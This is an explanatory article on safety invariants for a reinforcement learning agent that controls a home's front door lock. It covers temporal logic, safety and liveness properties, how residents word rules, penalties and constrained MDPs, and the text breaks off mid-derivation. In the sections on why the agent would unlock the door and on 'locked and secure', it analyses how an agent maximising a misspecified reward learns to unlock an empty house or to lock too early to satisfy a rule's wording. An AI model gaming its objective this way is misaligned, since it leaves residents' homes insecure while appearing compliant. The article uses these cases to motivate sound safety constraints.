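# Safety Invariants as Constraints on a Reinforcement Learning Agent in the Home

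## The home, the learning agent and the rule

A safety invariant is a condition on the state of a system that must be true at every moment. For a house, one invariant is "The front door is locked when nobody is home." People who lock the door themselves have little reason to state this rule exactly. There is more reason to do so when software controls the lock, and more still when the software learned its behaviour by trial and error, because no programmer specified what it would do in each situation. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that produces such software. A program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher totals. In homes the number usually represents energy, money or comfort, and it doesn't reflect whether the doors are locked unless somebody includes that.

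### The connected home

A connected home contains sensors and actuators. A contact sensor detects whether a door or window is open, and an occupancy sensor detects whether anybody is in an area. Actuators do physical work. For example, a motor throws the bolt of a lock, and a valve lets hot water into underfloor heating. *Supported device types* lists the sensors and actuators that work with Google's home platform, including door locks, boilers and bathtubs. Many of these products follow Matter, an industry standard that lets devices of different brands work together. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter Data Model and device types*, a Matter lock reports whether it is locked, unlocked or moving between the two, accepts commands to lock and unlock, and raises an alarm if it jams.

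A hub connects the devices to the software. As Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) describe in *Smart Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a lock sends a message in its own format, the hub translates it into a common event such as "door locked", and every app subscribed to that event receives it and can respond with a command. The hub's software also keeps a record of the home's state. In Home Assistant, an open-source platform, each light, switch or person has an entry with an identifier, a current state ("off", "home") and some attributes such as brightness (*Understanding automations*). Programs read this record rather than observing the house directly, so their information is only as accurate as the sensors and always lags slightly behind them.

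Most home automation consists of trigger-action rules, the simplest of which take the form "if motion, then light on". *TAPInspector* (2021), a paper on verifying such rules, calls this the most popular way of programming connected devices and names Samsung SmartThings, IFTTT and Apple HomeKit among the platforms that support it. A rule may also have a condition. In an example from Home Assistant, the living-room lights go on when a resident arrives home and it is after sunset. The arrival is the trigger, the event that starts the rule. The platform then checks the condition, that it is after sunset, against the current state.

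That distinction matters for locks. The rule "when the last person leaves, lock the door" fires once, at the departure. If somebody unlocks the door from a phone an hour later, the rule does not fire again, because nobody has departed, and the door stays unlocked until evening. Only the invariant covers that period, although most people would read the two sentences as the same instruction. *TAPInspector* also notes that the action may come some time after the trigger, because an app has a built-in wait or the platform is slow to handle the event. In addition, each rule controls only its own device. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani give the example of a heater that comes on below a set temperature, whatever else is going on in the house, and they see this narrowness as one reason to want a controller that takes in all the devices together.

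### A home with 24 states

Five yes-or-no variables describe a small example home: whether the lock is locked, the door is open, the residents are home, the residents are awake, and there is smoke. The state of the home is the set of all five values at one moment. There are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but eight have residents who are both away and asleep. Whether residents sleep elsewhere is irrelevant to this home, so leaving those eight out gives 24 states.

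The agent has four actions: lock, unlock, heat, and do nothing. It cannot open or close the door, and it cannot stop a resident from turning the lock by hand.

With only 24 states, one can check a rule by counting the states it excludes. "The front door is locked when nobody is home" excludes the four states in which the residents are away and the lock is unlocked, since the door may be open or closed and there may be smoke or not. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani's version, which they give as an example of a safety policy (the set of rules for a home), also requires a locked door when everyone in the house is asleep. This excludes four more states, for a total of eight. In six of the 24 states, the bolt is thrown while the door is open, which is possible with a real lock but keeps nobody out.

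### How the agent learns

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The transition probabilities give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the action, and they account for everything the agent does not control. Suppose the residents are away, the door is closed and unlocked, and the agent sends the lock command. The door is nearly always locked in the next state, but occasionally the bolt jams or a resident comes back in that same minute.

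The agent's policy is its decision rule, a function from states to actions. (It shares a word with the home's safety policy and nothing else.) Learning means changing this function so as to raise the return, the sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent makes one decision a minute and γ = 0.99, a reward an hour away counts about 55% as much as an immediate one.

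One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The example home needs 24 × 4 = 96 such estimates. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, the agent corrects one of them:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the value of the step (the reward plus the best estimate from the new state) and the value the agent had expected. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference the agent adds to its old estimate. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network when there are too many states to list.

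The agent can improve its estimate for an action only by trying it, so it has to explore, which means sometimes choosing an action that does not look best. Usually, it picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate.

Exploring in an occupied house carries risks even when the agent controls only the heating. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, list discomfort, wasted energy and strain on equipment among them. They ran a learning controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, starting it off on historical data. It used 20.9% less heat-pump energy than a constant thermostat setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), and the occupants reported discomfort three times. By their count, all earlier peer-reviewed field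 tests of such controllers in residential buildings totalled 43 days. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, avoided live exploration by training their agent in a simulated copy of a real dwelling, then installing it there with learning turned off.

These are heating projects, which is typical. The work that *Capacity-constrained demand response in smart grids using deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reviews balances cost against comfort, and *HMPC-assisted Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart Home Energy Management* (2025) has much the same aims. Few such controllers are on sale; Manjavacas and colleagues call commercial ones "virtually non-existent". Enphase Energy (2026) advertises a thermostat that uses AI to optimise heating and cooling, but does not name the method. Shivam, in *How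 smart home is becoming interface between AI agents and physical world*, reports that most of the agents on sale for homes in late 2026 are language models, including Google's Gemini for Home and Amazon's Alexa+. A learning agent that controls the front door is therefore mostly a research subject. It is also the case where one can describe most exactly what a rule does, and the difficulties with sensors and people arise whatever kind of program sends the commands.

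### Why it would unlock the door

Exploration is the simpler reason. If the residents are out for nine hours and the agent decides once a minute, it makes 540 decisions. With ε at 0.1, about 54 of those are random, and a quarter of the random ones are "unlock". The agent therefore sends the unlock command to an empty house thirteen or fourteen times in a working day, because it does not yet have a reliable estimate to act on. Training in a simulator moves this exploration out of the real house.

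It does not address the other reason for unlocking the door, which is that doing so may increase the agent's reward. Bertino and Nadjm-Tehrani describe a reward for home controllers, from a system called Jarvis, that measures how far the agent meets goals such as low energy use and subtracts the delay, waiting and discomfort it causes. In a simplified version that counts only waiting, the agent loses one point whenever a resident comes home to a locked door and has to dig for the key. If the resident's arrival brings that loss k steps after the next reward, keeping the door locked has a return of −γᵏ, and unlocking it beforehand has a return of 0. Zero is larger for every k, so the best policy unlocks the door. The agent has no reason to do it late, because unlocking at 08:15 earns the same as unlocking at 17:29. If the agent also receives a tiny penalty for battery use each time the motor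 turns, the best policy is never to lock the door.

The agent has learned correctly, because it has found the behavior that maximizes the reward it received. More training would only reinforce that behavior.

Experience is unlikely to correct an agent that leaves an empty house unlocked. A heating agent that lets the bedroom go cold gets a complaint the same night and can learn from it. Leaving an empty house unlocked has no bad consequence on almost every day of the year, and an agent trained in a simulator that doesn't model burglary will never be penalized for it.

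An agent that controls windows or doors has a strong incentive to open them to save energy. The incentive is weaker in the example home, where the agent can unlock the door but cannot open it. *Optimal control of HVAC and window systems for natural ventilation* presents a Q-learning controller that operates windows together with heating and cooling to reduce energy use and thermal discomfort. In *Reinforcement learning for control of passive heating and cooling*, researchers trained agents on a simulated house in Albany, New York, and evaluated them in that climate and six others. The learned operation of windows, shades and night insulation cut heating and cooling loads by 47–76% compared with having no such measures. These are good results by the researchers' standard of energy and temperature, but an open ground-floor window scores well on that standard whether or not anybody is home.

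### One day

The table covers the example home from one morning into the next night. Each row gives the state, then the agent's action, with a question mark where the choice is in doubt.

| Time | What has happened | Lock | Door | Residents | Smoke | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:30 | Night is ending | locked | closed | home, asleep | no | heat |
| 08:10 | A resident turns the lock by hand and opens the door | unlocked | open | home, awake | no | do nothing |
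| 08:11 | The last resident has left and shut the door | unlocked | closed | away | no | lock |
| 08:12 | The bolt has moved | locked | closed | away | no | do nothing |
| 16:45 | The house has cooled down | locked | closed | away | no | heat |
| 17:25 | The residents are five minutes away | locked | closed | away | no | unlock? |
| 17:30 | The residents come in | unlocked | open | home, awake | no | do nothing |
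| 23:00 | They have gone to bed and forgotten the lock | unlocked | closed | home, asleep | no | lock |
| 02:10 | Something is burning in the kitchen | locked | closed | home, asleep | yes | unlock? |

The rows for 08:12, 16:45 and 17:25 show the same state, so an agent that knew only the five variables could not tell these times apart or learn to heat the home before the residents return. A working controller also needs a clock and a thermometer. Manjavacas and colleagues give their controller the indoor and outdoor temperature, humidity, wind, sunshine, the hour and the date. Adding only the hour to the example home turns 24 states into 576. The rule about the lock uses none of this information, so the small version of the home is enough for studying it.

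This day raises three questions. The first is what the rule means. At 08:11 the house is empty and unlocked even though the agent sends the right command at once, so either the rule has already been violated or it means something looser than its wording. The second is what enforces the rule. At 17:25 unlocking the door earns more reward, so something other than the current reward must keep the agent from doing it. The third is what the rule misses. It applies only when the residents are away, so it does not cover 02:10, when they are in bed and the house is filling with smoke. The stricter version, which includes sleeping residents, does apply then, but it requires the door to stay locked.

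## What "the door must always be locked" can mean

At 08:11 the last resident of the example home has left, the door is unlocked, and the agent is sending the lock command. Whether the unlocked door breaks the rule at that moment depends on how the rule is written.

Formally, an invariant is a set of permitted states. A run of the home is the sequence of its states, s₀, s₁, s₂, …, here one per minute. The invariant holds on a run if every state in the run is permitted. "The front door is locked when nobody is home" permits 20 of the 24 states, and the state at 08:11 is one of the other four. So the household broke the rule for one step that morning, although nobody was careless and the agent reacted at once.

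A program can check an invariant from the current state alone, but many sensible rules also depend on earlier states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) contrasts a water tank that must never hold less than one liter with a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens. Only the tank's rule is an invariant. Either position of the valve is allowed, so checking its rule requires knowing how long the valve stayed open before it closed.

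### Safety and liveness

The valve still has something in common with the tank: when things go wrong, one can point to the moment. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. They treat a property as a set of infinite runs, namely the runs that comply with it. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair:

for every run σ not in P, there is a step i such that s₀s₁…sᵢβ is not in P, whatever the continuation β.

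Computer scientists call such a beginning a bad prefix. Every invariant is a safety property, because the part of a run that ends at the first forbidden state is a bad prefix. For the valve, the bad prefix ends when the valve closes after two seconds.

Liveness is the opposite case, in which no finite beginning is ever beyond repair:

for every finite beginning α, there is a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

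"After the last person leaves, the door is eventually locked" is a liveness property. However long the door stays unlocked, the rule has not been broken, because somebody may still lock it, so no violation could ever trigger an alarm. A householder who says "eventually" probably has a deadline in mind. Stating that deadline, such as "locked within 30 seconds", turns the rule into a safety property, because the rule is broken if the door is still unlocked when the time runs out.

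Liveness properties are also useful. A door that never unlocks satisfies every safety rule about locking, but it violates the liveness property that Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service, which requires every request to be met eventually. *TAPInspector* checks home automations for both safety and liveness violations, and found 533 violations arising from interactions between rules in 1,108 apps on the market.

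Many rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, and their example of an "until" rule also applies to the door. "The door stays locked until a resident comes home" combines the safety property "nobody unlocks the door before a resident comes home" with the liveness property "a resident eventually comes home". The agent can influence only the first, so a designer who wants guarantees from the agent should remove the second from the rule.

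### Always, next, and a rule with a memory

The usual notation for such rules is linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). G, read "always", means that what follows holds at every step. X, read "next", means that it holds one step later. There are also F for "eventually" and U for "until". The lock rule becomes

G (away → locked)

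The arrow constrains nothing when its left side is false, so while somebody is home the lock may be in either position. With "next" one can write the looser rule that 08:11 seems to call for:

G ((away ∧ ¬locked) → X locked)

If the house is empty and unlocked now, it is locked a minute later. The example home satisfies this condition on the day described earlier, but would violate it on a day when a resident comes straight back for her umbrella. A minute later she is in the hall and the door is still unlocked, which is harmless. Ending the formula with X (locked ∨ home) fixes this. Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to see, and the software enforces the formula as written.

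To check a formula as the day goes on, software translates it into a safety automaton, a machine with finitely many states that takes in one reading of the home at each step and updates its state. In Alshiekh and colleagues' definition, some states are safe, and a run complies if the automaton never leaves them. An invariant needs only two states, "fine so far" and "violated". The umbrella rule needs a third, "lock due", which the automaton enters when a reading shows an empty, unlocked house. At the next reading it returns to "fine so far" if the door is locked or somebody is home, and otherwise moves to "violated".

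A rule with a duration needs a timer. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, a system that turns residents' stated wishes into automation rules, write t∗p for "p has been true for at least t seconds" and implement it as a countdown. For the rule "never unlocked for more than 30 seconds while nobody is home", p is "away and unlocked". If the home takes a reading every ten seconds, the automaton looks like this:

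| Timer before the reading | Reading: away and unlocked | Any other reading |
|---|---|---|
| off | 30 | off |
| 30 | 20 | off |
| 20 | 10 | off |
| 10 | violated | off |
| violated | violated | violated |

AutoTap translates "more than 30 seconds" as "at least 30", so the rule fails at exactly 30. The timer is the only history needed to check the rule. It doesn't matter who left, or how often the door was unlocked earlier in the day. AutoTap reduces the number of states by subtracting the smallest positive timer value from all running timers at once, so timers at 30 and 100 seconds go to 0 and 70 in a single step. It can skip the states in between because no time-related condition changes in them.

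The agent needs the timer too, because the 24 states don't record how long the house has stood unlocked. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), a method for enforcing such rules during learning, uses the standard remedy of pairing each state of the home with a state of the automaton and letting the agent learn on the pairs. Of the 24 × 5 = 120 pairs, only 32 can occur before a violation: the 20 harmless states with the timer off, and the four dangerous ones with the timer at 30, 20 or 10. An agent without the timer could still comply by locking at the first opportunity, but it couldn't hold the door for 15 seconds for the woman with the umbrella and then lock it in time. More generally, Goodall and Belardinelli point out that for rules beyond simple invariants, a policy without memory may miss the required level of safety or perform worse than it has to.

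### Five versions of the lock rule

| Version | Formula | What it excludes | An ordinary event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always locked | G locked | 12 of 24 states | Anybody uses the door |
| Locked whenever nobody is home | G (away → locked) | 4 of 24 states | The last person leaves |
| No unlock command while nobody is home | G ¬(away ∧ unlock sent) | 8 of 96 pairs of state and action | Somebody lets a plumber in by phone |
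| Never unlocked for more than 30 seconds while nobody is home | G ¬(30∗(away ∧ ¬locked)) | No single state, only histories | A parent straps a child into the car |
| Locked whenever everyone is asleep | G (asleep → locked) | 4 of 24 states | Everyone dozes off before locking up |

Taken literally, "always locked" forbids anyone to enter or leave. That would suit a cellar door that nobody uses, but a resident breaks the rule by leaving through the front door at 08:10 or coming back at 17:30.

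Even under the more reasonable-sounding rule, "locked whenever nobody is home", the last person to leave briefly violates it, because they have to step outside before locking the door with a key. A smarter lock doesn't help much. The first person back violates the rule again by unlocking the door while the house is still empty. Readings taken once a minute may miss both moments, so whether the household counts as compliant depends partly on how often the lock is checked. More importantly for the agent, the rule requires an action as well as forbidding one. Once the house is empty and unlocked, "do nothing" and "heat" both prolong the violation, and only "lock" ends it.

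The rule about commands never requires the agent to act. If it covers only the agent's own commands, an agent that never touches the lock obeys it, even if the house stands unlocked from 08:11 until evening. This version does forbid the early unlocking at 17:25, and it is the only one of the five rules that the agent can be sure of keeping, since nobody else can break it. If the rule covers everybody's commands, a resident who unlocks the door from the office for a plumber breaks it. So does an automation that Hazazi and Shehab mention in their study of 21 smart-lock owners, which unlocks the door when the doorbell camera recognizes a familiar face. AutoTap's template for this kind of rule, "[event] should only happen when [state]", checks the state just before the event. Applied to every unlocking, by hand or by software, it would count an ordinary homecoming as a violation, because the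 house was empty a moment earlier.

A command can also change the state of a door some time after it is sent. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, describe a resident whose arriving car triggers an unlock request that stays valid for three minutes. A squirrel behind the house sets off the intruder sensor, which has priority and keeps the front door locked. She walks round, sees the squirrel, and goes in at the back. When the intruder alert clears, the request is still valid, so the front door unlocks with nobody standing at it. A rule that checked commands only when they were sent would miss this. They propose cancelling a manual request as soon as something overrides it.

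The 30-second version comes closest to what people do with ordinary doors. The door can be unlocked while someone leaves or comes home, but somebody must then lock it. An agent that decides once a minute can't reliably keep this rule, so the home needs sensor readings every few seconds and an agent that acts on them. A jammed bolt breaks the rule whatever the agent does. A parent who spends two minutes at the car and means to go back for a bag also breaks it, unless the agent locks her out first. Zave and colleagues chose one minute for their own lock, whether it is unlocked by keypad or key. They reason that the door should relock at night, but not before the person who unlocked it has time to walk through. They also concede that people dislike fixing a duration in advance for situations they can't predict.

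For sleeping residents the trouble is the word "everyone". One person reading in bed lifts the rule for the whole house. Someone who comes home at one in the morning, with everybody inside asleep, breaks it on the doorstep. Zave and colleagues avoid the question by having residents set the hours of the night, which is easier to check and wrong on some nights. (The smoke at 02:10 is a different difficulty, a conflict between this rule and another.)

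Three of the versions are about states, one is about commands and one is about sequences, and none covers the example home by itself. A workable safety policy would probably combine at least two: the agent never unlocks an empty house, and it never leaves one unlocked for more than 30 seconds. The command rule stops the agent from causing the problem, and the timed rule makes it lock the door when other people have left an empty house unlocked. Some rule languages for homes can express such combinations, including the one in *Maverick* (Mazhar, Li and colleagues, 2023), which covers the order of past events.

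### Locked and secure

All five versions use the word "locked", which in the example home refers to the bolt's reported position. But residents care about whether a stranger can walk in. The door counts as secure if it is closed and the bolt is engaged in the frame. Only six of the 12 locked states are secure, because in the others the door is open.

The gap means the agent can satisfy a good rule by locking the door too early. If it extends the bolt while the last resident is still on the threshold, the home is never both empty and unlocked, so G (away → locked) always holds, but the bolt hits the frame and the door can't shut. An agent that loses reward for violations could well learn to do this, since only locking early removes the violation at 08:11.

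Replacing the word fixes the meaning:

G (away → (closed ∧ locked))

The new rule excludes six states, two more than the old one. In both added states, the door is open, the bolt is thrown and nobody is home, with smoke in one and not in the other. The new rule is more accurate, but it is harder to enforce because the agent can't return to compliance from these states by itself. It can retract the bolt but can't close the door.

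AutoTap had a similar problem. Its developers gave it 158 sets of correct rules that study participants had written, and it produced working automations for 157. The exception was a rule that an oven door had to be both closed and locked whenever someone named Bobbie was in the kitchen. If Bobbie walks in while the oven is open, the home has to take two actions immediately, and AutoTap found no solution.

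### From a wish to an automation

AutoTap also shows how an invariant can be useful before a learning agent is involved. Its standard example is a window that should be closed when it rains. The rule "if it begins to rain, close the window" fires once, so it does nothing if somebody opens the window later. AutoTap derives two rules from the invariant G (raining → closed): close the window if rain begins while it is open, and close it if it opens while rain is falling.

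AutoTap builds one automaton for everything the devices and the weather can do and another that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. Combining them gives an automaton that contains every possible violation. A run that violates a safety property can't recover, so AutoTap only has to find the steps that enter the violating part and write a rule that fires at each of them. It leaves all other behavior alone. For instance, it won't keep the window closed in sunshine, although that would satisfy the invariant. When choosing the response, it discards anything that no device can bring about, such as stopping the rain.

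For the lock, the same procedure finds two crossings. The last person leaves while the door is unlocked, or somebody unlocks the door while the house is empty. In both cases the response is to lock the door.

Whether the example home satisfies its invariant depends on what "always" means. Rain begins while the window is open, so the home is briefly in a forbidden state. Zhang and colleagues call such a state transient, because a rule immediately moves the home out of it, and they accept transient violations. By that standard the home complies at 08:11. This convention is sensible for windows, but it is looser than Alpern and Schneider's meaning of "always", under which a violation cannot be remedied once it has happened. Anyone who reads that a system guarantees an invariant should therefore find out which meaning its makers used.

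### What residents write and what they expect

Zhang and colleagues asked 71 American users of smart devices for ten statements each about how their homes should behave, and sorted the answers into seven templates. Half of the participants saw examples first. Among those who didn't, 40.6% of the statements were about a single state with no condition attached ("Smart refrigerator should always be on"). Only 1.6% tied one state to another, as "locked whenever nobody is home" does, and 0.9% mentioned how long a state should last. Among those who saw examples, the last two shares were 7.5% each. The question asked for statements that hold at all times "with only occasional exceptions, if any", so participants could leave the exceptions unstated, and apparently they did. A resident who says "the door should always be locked" most likely means one of the conditional versions and expects the listener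 to know that.

The popular alternative is to restrict an event, as about a quarter of the unprompted statements (26.3%) did, but this also leaves a gap. The rule "My smart window should never be opened while the AC is on" doesn't cover a window that is already open when the air conditioning starts, just as a ban on unlocking doesn't cover a door that nobody locked.

In a second AutoTap study, Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 78 people to write either if-then rules or invariants, and gave each person seven of 14 tasks. On all 14, a larger share of the invariant group answered correctly, and the difference was statistically significant on five. The clearest difference was on a task about a robot vacuum that gets stuck on curtain cords when the curtains are open. Preventing this takes two if-then rules, and under 5% of the people writing rules wrote both, while over 55% of those writing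 invariants solved the task. Where one if-then rule was enough, the two groups did about equally well. The study's design somewhat favored invariants, as the researchers acknowledge, because the tasks came from wishes that people had expressed as invariants in the first study. Participants also didn't find invariants easier to use. Invariants had a mean usability score of 63.2, against 70.4 for if-then rules, a difference just short of significance (p = 0.052).

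Small changes in a rule's wording can greatly affect whether people state it correctly. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), 174 smart-home users filled in rule templates for three goals. They succeeded 74% of the time when the goal was to keep windows closed in the rain, 51% when it was to keep a dryer off until after five, and 28% when it was to keep a room cool at night. For the window goal, 97% got "I always want …" right, but only 64% got "… should always be active while …" right, which is the template a lock rule would need. With the template "… and … should [always/never] occur together", 89% of people who chose "never" answered correctly, and nobody who chose "always" did. No correct answer exists with "always", because it requires each condition to hold whenever the other does. People made the same mistake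 in the AutoTap study's vacuum task, where "curtain open and vacuum on should always occur together" starts the vacuum whenever somebody opens the curtain.

When McCall and colleagues let people describe their goals freely, participants gave the kind of conditional rules for the lock that were rare in the AutoTap survey. One wanted the doors locked "whenever I am not home", and another wanted them locked when leaving and while sleeping. People seem to have the right rule in mind but leave out part of it when they have to use a template.

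Repairing a rule is easier than writing one, at least when the fault has already been found. In a separate group of 273 users, 80% of those who saw a faulty lock automation fixed it once they knew which rule caused the problem. Additional information about the state of the home, or the whole chain of events, made no significant difference. Finding the fault unaided is harder. Littman, Ur and Lu watched 30 people spend a total of 84 hours debugging automations in a simulated home, and without added tools the participants often failed. Timing is part of the difficulty. Only about a third of McCall and colleagues' participants could spot a set of rules that ignored how long an action takes, and *Supporting Mental Model Accuracy* traces similar misreadings to interfaces that don't distinguish an event, such as "the door locks", from a lasting state, such as "the door is locked".

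Rules are even harder to read correctly when several of them control the same lock. Zave and colleagues designed a front door with four features, in descending order of priority: operation by keypad, locking when sensors detect an intruder, unlocking when a resident's car arrives, and locking at night. The highest-priority feature with a current request controls the lock. If no feature has a current request, the lock stays as it is. In a pilot study, 20 employees of a large American company read a 350-word manual and then predicted the lock's position in 20 scenarios. They were right 88% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The end of a timed request confused them. They understood that the door unlocks for a minute, but not whether it then relocks, returns to its earlier position or stays unlocked.

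Yarosh and Zave (2017) studied the mental models behind such mistakes in *Locked or Not?*. Yarosh's *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* describes a resident who drives home with a car full of groceries and is still carrying them in five minutes later, and asks whether the door is locked. Under the lock's design, it is unlocked. The car's arrival unlocked it for three minutes, and when that time ran out, it stayed unlocked because no other feature acts on the lock during the day. 87% of people answered wrongly, and nobody got every question in the study right. (The pilot's 88% is an average over many scenarios, most of them easier.) People expected an automated lock to err on the side of locking, even where an ordinary lock would have stayed open and where staying open was more convenient.

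That expectation is stricter than any of the conditional rules. When the resident is at home, both G (away → locked) and the 30-second version allow the door to be locked or unlocked. The agent's reward therefore determines whether the door is locked during those five minutes, and a reward that counts only waiting at the door favors leaving it unlocked. A household that expects "locked unless somebody is using it" would have to add that as another rule.

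## Penalties, cost budgets and masks

The agent can always keep one version of the lock rule, which is never to send the unlock command while nobody is home. But its reward favors breaking this rule, because it loses a point when a resident comes home to a locked door. A designer can penalize each violation, limit the average amount of violation, or remove the command from the agent's choices whenever the house is empty. These methods provide quite different guarantees, not just stricter or looser versions of the same one.

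### A penalty sets a price

Suppose the designer subtracts p points for every minute in which the house is empty and unlocked. The residents come home at some minute from 17:21 to 17:35, each equally likely, and the agent has learned this. For simplicity, the bolt moves instantly and moving it loses no points. Each minute, the agent chooses whether the door will be unlocked for the next one. Unlocking loses p points for certain and saves one point if the residents arrive in that minute, which has probability q. Breaking the rule therefore raises the agent's expected score whenever q > p.

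At 17:20 there are 15 possible arrival times left, so q is 1/15, or about 0.07. If nobody has come by 17:25, ten are left and q is 0.1. At 17:34 only one is left and q is 1. The best policy depends on the penalty as follows:

| Penalty per minute | When the best policy unlocks the empty house |
|---|---|
| 0 | At any time of day |
| 0.05 | From 17:20 |
| 0.1 | From 17:26 |
| 0.5 | At 17:34 |
| More than 1 | Never |

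With a penalty of 0.05, the door stands unlocked for eight minutes on an average evening. The agent loses 0.4 points in penalties but avoids a one-point deduction for waiting, so it has correctly learned that breaking the rule raises its score. A penalty of 1.5 prevents this, but only while the deduction for waiting is one point. If somebody later doubles that deduction because the residents complained, the agent starts unlocking the door at 17:34 again, although nobody changed the rule or its penalty.

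Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give an even smaller example, with four states. The agent loses a point per step and should reach a goal two steps away, but an unsafe state that also ends the run is only one step away. Going to the goal costs two points and going to the unsafe state costs one, so the best policy heads straight for the unsafe state until entering it costs more than two. They also derive a general threshold. To make the best policy as safe as possible whatever the task, the reward in an unsafe state must be lower than

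(R_min − R_max) × D / C

and also lower than R_min. R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards, and D is the longest expected time to the end of a run. C lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the choice of policy affects the chance of ending safely. In the four-state example this gives (−1 − 0) × 2 / 1 = −2, as before. The more the outcome depends on luck, the smaller C is and the larger the penalty has to be. "As safe as possible" means the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state, which may be above zero.

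A delay between the mistake and the penalty also raises the price. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats an unsafe state as final, so that the agent stays there and receives −K at every later step. Suppose a wrong action leads to such a state after H steps. At best, the agent collects the highest reward, r_max, until then. A safe action brings at least the lowest reward, r_min, for ever. The safe action is worth more even in this comparison if

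K > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between −1 and 0 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty K has to exceed 1.01 if the unsafe state follows after one minute, and about 230 if it follows after nine hours. A designer who penalizes the burglary instead of the unlocked door would need the larger penalty, and could apply it only after a burglary.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, under mild assumptions, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy avoid failure wherever the agent can avoid it. Any larger penalty also works and leaves the best safe policy unchanged. But they add that one often can't compute the smallest sufficient penalty, and that an arbitrarily large one can make exploration poor and the numerical problem badly behaved. Nangue Tasse and colleagues found this trade-off in a grid world with lava, where small penalties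 led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning.

Penalties need no model of the house and work with any learning algorithm, and Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which penalties did better than a well-known method built for constraints. The basic weakness of penalties in a home is that the agent learns about a penalty by incurring it. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, class penalties as soft constraints, under which the agent may try everything and is most likely to be unsafe early in training. Violations don't always fade with practice, either. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent crossing slippery ground near lava without any protection. The agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training.

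### A budget for violations

A constrained MDP keeps reward and violations in separate accounts. Each step has a cost c as well as a reward. For the lock, c is 1 for each minute in which the house is empty and unlocked, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes its expected return subject to

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

where E is the average over everything that chance might bring, T is the number of steps and d is the cost budget. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this formula, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the version with several costs, each with its own limit. The gain over a penalty is that d is in minutes. The designer no longer has to decide how many points an unlocked minute is worth.

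A budget of one unlocked minute a day still allows long lapses. It amounts to 365 minutes over a year, so an agent that is perfect on 364 days and leaves the house unlocked for six hours on the other, far longer than a burglar needs, has used 360 minutes and is within budget. The budget also doesn't cap the total for an actual year, because it limits an expectation. Suppose that every morning the agent has a 1/540 probability of leaving the door unlocked for the whole nine-hour (540-minute) absence. The expected time unlocked is then one minute a day, so the agent complies with its budget even on the days it leaves the door unlocked, which happens about once every year and a half.

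Many algorithms also discount costs in the same way as rewards, so later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99 and a step of one minute, a six-hour violation at the start of a run has a discounted cost of about 97. If the same violation starts three hours into the run, its discounted cost is about 16.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) distinguishes three requirements. The first is a limit on expected cost. The second is that the state is permitted at every step, which is the requirement an invariant expresses. The third is that the whole run contains no violation, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.01, the third would allow a violation of any length in one household in a hundred.

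Setting the budget to zero seems to restore the invariant, because costs are never negative and their expected total can be zero only if violations have zero probability. In the example home, though, no policy meets a zero budget for unlocked minutes, because the residents themselves go out at 08:11 without locking the house. A zero budget for the agent's own unlock commands is achievable, but a learning algorithm may not find a policy that meets it, or may exceed the budget while learning.

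For a small home with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy within a budget. Neural networks require a different method. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) is the historical reference point, and it presented its method as the first general-purpose one with guarantees during training. In each round, the algorithm runs the current policy and estimates each action's advantage for both reward and cost, meaning how far the total after that action differs from the policy's average. Then it looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that have an estimated cost within d and differ little from the current policy. The step size δ limits this difference because the estimates come from the current policy's behavior and are reliable only near it.

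Since these are estimates, the method promises only to nearly satisfy the constraint. The expected discounted cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

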